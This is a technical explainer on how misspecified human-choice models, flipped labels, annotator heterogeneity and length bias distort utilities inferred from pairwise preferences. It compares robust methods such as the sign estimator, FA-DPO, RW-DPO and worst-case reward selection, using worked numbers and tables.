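| Item | Wins against the reference | Estimate, reliability 1 (correct) | Estimate, reliability 2 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New item | 2 of 2 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Familiar item | 15 of 20 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

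The new item's two wins could easily be luck, and with the correct reliability, the prior keeps its estimate below the familiar item's. Assuming a reliability of 2 has the same effect as widening the prior to a standard deviation of 2 and then halving the estimates. The wider prior shrinks the new item's estimate too little, so the new item ranks above the familiar one.

### Overlooking flipped answers

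Now suppose the analyst has the right reliability, but 10% of the recorded answers are the reverse of what the Bradley-Terry model generated, perhaps because people clicked the wrong button. The better item then wins with probability 0.1 + 0.8σ(d), where d is the gap and σ is the logistic curve. An analyst who doesn't know about the flips reads these win rates as ordinary Bradley-Terry ones:

| True gap | Recorded win rate | Inferred gap |
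|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.8% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 86.2% | 1.83 |
| 6 | 89.8% | 2.18 |

Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. A gap of 0.5 loses about a fifth of its size, and a gap of 3 loses two-fifths. Since the recorded win rate never exceeds 90%, no estimated gap can be larger than 2.20.

The better item still wins most of its comparisons, so the analyst correctly orders any two items that people compare directly, but can misorder items linked only through others. Suppose A is 3 units above B, and people compare the two directly. C is 2.8 units above B, but the two are linked only through D, which is halfway between them. The analyst infers 1.83 for the gap between A and B and 1.06 for each of the two 1.4-unit gaps, which puts C about 2.1 above B and ahead of A. This can't happen if people compare all pairs equally often, because the fitted utilities then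 rank the items by their total number of wins.

Overlooked flips also lead to bad decisions about risk. If A is 6 units above B and B is 1 unit above C, a gamble between A and C is better than B whenever the chance of A exceeds 14%. An analyst who overlooks flips and infers gaps of 2.18 and 0.78 puts the break-even point at 26%, and so wrongly turns down a gamble with a 20% chance of A. Skalse and colleagues' test for ambiguity, which checks whether the remaining candidates all lead to the same decision, also works for wrong models. A wrong reliability passes this test for gambles because it doesn't change which option the analyst picks, but overlooked flips fail it.

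Unlike either of these mistakes, a directional bias can make the worse item win most of its direct comparisons with the better one. If being longer adds 1.5 units to an answer's perceived quality, the longer answer will win most comparisons with any shorter answer that is better by less than 1.5 units. A small bias does limited harm, though. With a bias of 0.1 units, the analyst picks the wrong item only when the two are nearly tied, and loses at most 0.1 units.

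### Does a nearly correct model give nearly correct utilities?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether this is true in general. They study inferences from people's behaviour, but the mathematics also applies to comparisons. They measure the error in a model by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is the average, over the person's answers, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the assumed one, and it is zero when the model is right. Their positive theorem is

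(inferred value − true value)² ≤ (2/c) × KL,

leaving sampling error aside. The number c is the least curvature of the log-likelihood, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the utilities move away from their best values.

With unlimited data, the assumed model's average log-likelihood at the true utilities falls short of the best any model could achieve by exactly the KL divergence. It is therefore below the assumed model's own maximum by at most the KL divergence. If the log-likelihood has a downward curvature of at least c everywhere, the utilities that maximize it are within √(2KL/c) of the true ones.

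For the gap of 3 with 10% flips, the KL divergence is 0.061 and c is 0.045, so the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is 2.7. The actual squared error is (3 − 1.83)², or 1.36. Hong and colleagues also assume that the person's true behaviour meets the curvature condition, which random flips violate for gaps above about 1.1. The bound still holds here because the short argument requires the condition only for the assumed model.

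The guarantee is weaker when one item in a pair is much better than the other. In the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability of 1, c equals P(1 − P), where P is the better item's chance of winning at the largest utility gap under consideration. It is 0.045 for a gap of 3 and 0.0025 for a gap of 6, so the same error in the model could cause 18 times as much squared error in the utilities.

Without the curvature condition, even a tiny error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred preferences. In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether they value low or high numbers. The analyst sees them choose 1 once and infers that θ is close to 1. But the person may have a θ close to 0 and greatly overvalue a narrow range of numbers around 1. This range can be so narrow that the model is almost exactly right on average, even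 though the only observed choice falls inside it. Hong and colleagues prove that such a person can be constructed for any dataset and any assumed model, as long as the possible actions form a continuous range.

Hong and colleagues state that the resulting squared error is more than half the largest possible. That is slightly too strong, because an inferred value in the middle of the range can be off by at most half the range, which gives a quarter of the largest squared error. Their conclusion still holds after this correction, but it matters little for comparisons. A comparison has only two possible answers, so a model with a tiny KL divergence must give both nearly the right probability, and there is no small region of answers where it could be badly wrong.

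Their experiments support the optimistic theorem. In navigation tasks with simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping or gave too much weight to immediate rewards, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the error in the model. To test real behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. However, each experiment involved inferring only one number, which leaves less room for error than a reward model with billions of parameters.

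*Human irrationality* reports that a larger error in the model, such as treating a biased person as merely noisy, can be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. This can happen because the paper scores each inference by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true rewards, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An analyst who assumes noisy but far-sighted planning concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one, and each further step towards the small reward seems to confirm this.

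In the same simulations, an analyst who knew which bias people had, but not how strong it was, often inferred their preferences much better than one who assumed plain noise. Even an analyst who assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better than one who assumed noise. This held when people looked a fixed number of steps ahead and the analyst assumed that they gradually discounted the future, and also in the reverse case.

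### Treating many people as one noisy person

Reward models usually pool many people's answers and treat their disagreements as random error. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose that 70% of people value A one unit more than B, and the other 30% value B ten units more than A. On average, people value B 2.3 units more. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 51% of all comparisons, and it would still win 51% if the minority cared a hundred times as much. An analyst who assumes that all the answers come from one noisy person infers that A is slightly better.

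The distortion can occur even when tastes are evenly balanced. Suppose people compare chatbot answers that vary in humour and clarity. Everyone values a unit of clarity at 1, while half value a unit of humour at 4 and the other half at −2, so its average value is also 1. Aouad and colleagues prove that, if the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the Bradley-Terry fit is proportional to a weighted average of people's values. Each person's weight is the average of P(1 − P) over the pairs, where P is that person's chance of picking the first answer, so people whose choices are easy to predict get little weight.

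In the example, if humour and clarity vary independently and by the same amount, the people who love humour get a weight of 0.089 and the people who dislike it get 0.141. Humour then counts only about a third as much as clarity in the fitted model. If A is one unit funnier than B but half a unit less clear, A is better by 0.5 units on average, yet the fitted model ranks B higher.

The sign estimator gets this example right. Like Manski's 1975 estimator, it picks the utilities that correctly predict the most choices and ignores how large each majority is. In the example, A beats B in 52% of comparisons, so predicting a win for A is right more often than not.

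This works in general only if the majority favours the item with the higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues prove that it does when people's tastes are symmetric around the average, meaning that every deviation is as common as its opposite. If two items have equal average utility, symmetry makes each win half the time. Raising one item's average raises everybody's chance of picking it, which pushes its win rate above half. Normally distributed tastes meet this condition, and so do the two equal groups who disagree about humour.

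Symmetry fails in the 70–30 example, and the sign estimator gives the same wrong answer as the ordinary method, the one the 51% majority prefers. So it doesn't protect a small group with intense preferences, which is where pooling does the most harm.

Ignoring the size of majorities also makes the method's error shrink as slowly as that of Manski's method, with the cube root of the number of comparisons. The method recovers the relative importance of different features but not the overall scale of the utilities. Counting correct predictions provides no gradient for training, so Aouad and colleagues replace the count with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training.

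One test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people. For each one, a language model received a summary of a real person's survey answers and estimated how likely that person would be to prefer one chatbot answer to another, for 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted utilities to each simulated person and treated the average as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the inferred and true values was 63° for the Bradley-Terry fit and 41° for the sign estimator, where 0° would be perfect. The Bradley-Terry fit put about 13% of pairs in the wrong order, and the sign estimator less than 8%. Sorting people into two groups and fitting each separately also improved on the Bradley-Terry fit, but by less, and using three or five groups was worse than using two.

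These tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method can work even when its assumption does not hold exactly. The version of *The Sign Estimator* presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also reports more accurate predictions on real human feedback.

The target itself, however, assumes that everyone has the same noise scale. Aouad and colleagues make this assumption to average utilities across people, but it again treats consistent people as if they cared more.

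### Allowing for flipped answers

A robust method should at least handle wrong clicks. SCoRa's resilience bound limits the harm from each bad answer, but it gives only a weak guarantee when bad answers make up a fixed share of a growing dataset. Estimating each annotator's reliability helps if the errors come from particular people rather than particular questions.

Other methods put flips into the likelihood. The simplest use Crowd-BT's formula with one flip rate, ε, for every answer instead of a separate rate for each person. If 10% of answers are flipped, an analyst who sets ε to 0.1 and sees a win rate of 86.2% recovers the true gap of 3. If no answers are flipped, the same correction overestimates the gap. A true gap of 2 gives a win rate of 88%, which the analyst reads as a gap of 3.7, and no finite gap can explain a win rate above 90%. In simulations on clean data by Luo, Kesireddy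 and Vallepu (*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026), the relative error in the inferred utilities was 0.16 for an ordinary fit, 0.31 for a likelihood with a flip rate and 0.45 for rDPO, a version of DPO that corrects for a fixed flip rate.

A single flip rate also gives easy and confusing questions the same chance of error. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets ε vary from pair to pair. Its method, FA-DPO, predicts ε from the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities under the language model and the current gap between the model's scores for them. Training alternates between improving these predictions and improving the language model. If ε is above one half, the method can treat the rejected answer as the preferred one.

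On one dataset with 40% of the choices flipped, a small model trained with FA-DPO picked the better answer in 70.8% of clean test pairs, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 54.1% for the best rival method. But these errors were much easier to learn than a distracted annotator's, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a formula based on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and flipped only pairs with a high predicted chance of error.

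One theorem shows that the method learns the right preferences if the flip probabilities are right, and another shows that it learns the right flip probabilities if the preferences are right. Neither guarantees success when the method has to learn both.

The features FA-DPO uses to predict flips also stay the same when the two answers swap places. The method can therefore learn that people make more mistakes on long answers, but not that they favour the longer of two answers.

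### A separate weight for every comparison

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, uses the same formula but gives each comparison its own weight, the chance that the recorded answer is not a flip. It doesn't try to predict which comparisons are unreliable. An answer with a weight of 1 is taken as recorded, one with a weight of one half has no effect, and one with a weight of 0 is reversed. If every weight could be set freely, any utilities could fit the data, so the method adds a penalty for lowering a weight. It begins with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weights of choices that clearly conflict with the trained model's predictions, and trains again. Choices that match the predictions keep a weight of exactly 1.

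A single answer is weak evidence of whether it was flipped. Even if the analyst knew the true utilities, and flipped and unflipped answers were equally common, the best possible test would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the utility gap between the two options. That is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires gaps of about log n, or about 10 for 20,000 comparisons. When flips are rare, most surprising answers to close questions come from ordinary noise. If 10% of answers are flipped, an answer that favors the worse option when the gap is 1 is a flip only 23% of the time.

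When simulated flips affected only clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped answers and less than 1% of the correct ones. In the main simulations, where flips were random, its relative error was 0.381, much lower than DPO's 0.632 but almost the same as the 0.385 of the likelihood with a flip rate. Fitting to the correct labels gave an error of 0.162.

Luo and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons, some of them flipped at random. Another AI model judged how often its answers beat those of DPO trained on clean data:

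| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, moves some weight to the reversed answer in every comparison. Its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet it did as well as RW-DPO. So the good results probably didn't come from finding the flips, or at least finding them isn't the only way to get such results. RW-DPO found only about 30% of the flips here, and at least half of the pairs it flagged had been labeled correctly.

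RW-DPO depends on its first round of DPO learning roughly the right preferences. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that flips linked to the content of the answers can prevent this, even if they are a minority. Suppose people wrongly pick the longer answer whenever the two are close in quality. The first round learns to favor length, so correct choices of shorter answers look like errors. RW-DPO then gives those choices less weight, which strengthens the bias. The consistency theorem excludes such cases by assuming a good start, and none of the experimental settings meets all of its other conditions.

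### Choosing for the worst case

An analyst can also stop looking for the one correct set of utilities and choose whatever does least badly under all the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, collect every reward function that is consistent with the data into a feasible set R. They then pick the option x that minimises

the largest value of L(r, x) over all r in R,

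where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. If the task is to estimate how strongly someone prefers one plan to another, the solution is simple. Find the smallest and largest values that any reward in the set allows, and report the midpoint. The error is then at most half the width of the range.

In one example, Alice attaches unknown values to three kinds of object along a road. After six pieces of feedback, her preference for always steering right over always steering left could be anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. The method estimates 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82, and the true value is 0.39. A method that picked an arbitrary reward from those consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The range includes both positive and negative values, so an analyst can see that the feedback doesn't settle which plan Alice prefers.

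The guarantee requires the true reward to be in the feasible set. In Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, each comparison removes every reward under which the rejected option is better, so one mistaken choice can remove the true reward. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and A is 0.5 units better than B. If the person picks A, the algorithm limits A's utility minus B's to between 0 and 1, and its midpoint estimate of 0.5 is correct. If they pick B by mistake, the estimate is −0.5 with a guaranteed error of at most 0.5, but the actual error is 1. If they pick A three times and B once, the only rewards left are those under which A and B are equally good.

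The wider framework also accepts an exact Bradley-Terry probability in place of an error-free choice, but then the error model has to be right. An analyst who doubts the model can allow several, which enlarges the set of possible values and makes the answer less precise. If A beats B 73% of the time and the reliability is between 1 and 2, the gap in value between them is between 0.5 and 1. The estimate that minimizes the worst-case error is 0.75, which is off by at most 0.25, and A is better than B throughout the range.

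Allowing for a directional bias adds more uncertainty. In the earlier example, a long answer seems one unit better than a short one. If a bias towards length could account for 0 to 1.5 units of that apparent gap, the true gap lies between −0.5 and 1, so the long answer may be worse. The method estimates the gap as 0.25, with an error of up to 0.75.
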